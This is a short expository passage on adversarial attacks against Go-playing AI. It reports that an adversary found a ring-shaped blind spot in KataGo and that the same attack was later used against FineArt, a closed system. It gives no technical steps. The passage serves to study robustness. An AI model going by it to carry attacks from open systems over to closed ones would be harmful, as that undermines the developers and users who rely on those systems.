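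Years of public use are weak evidence that a system has no serious faults, since apparently nobody had exploited KataGo's ring error before the adversary did. Wang and colleagues also warn that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. People have already done this in Go, using the ring attack found in KataGo to beat FineArt, whose developers have never released its network.
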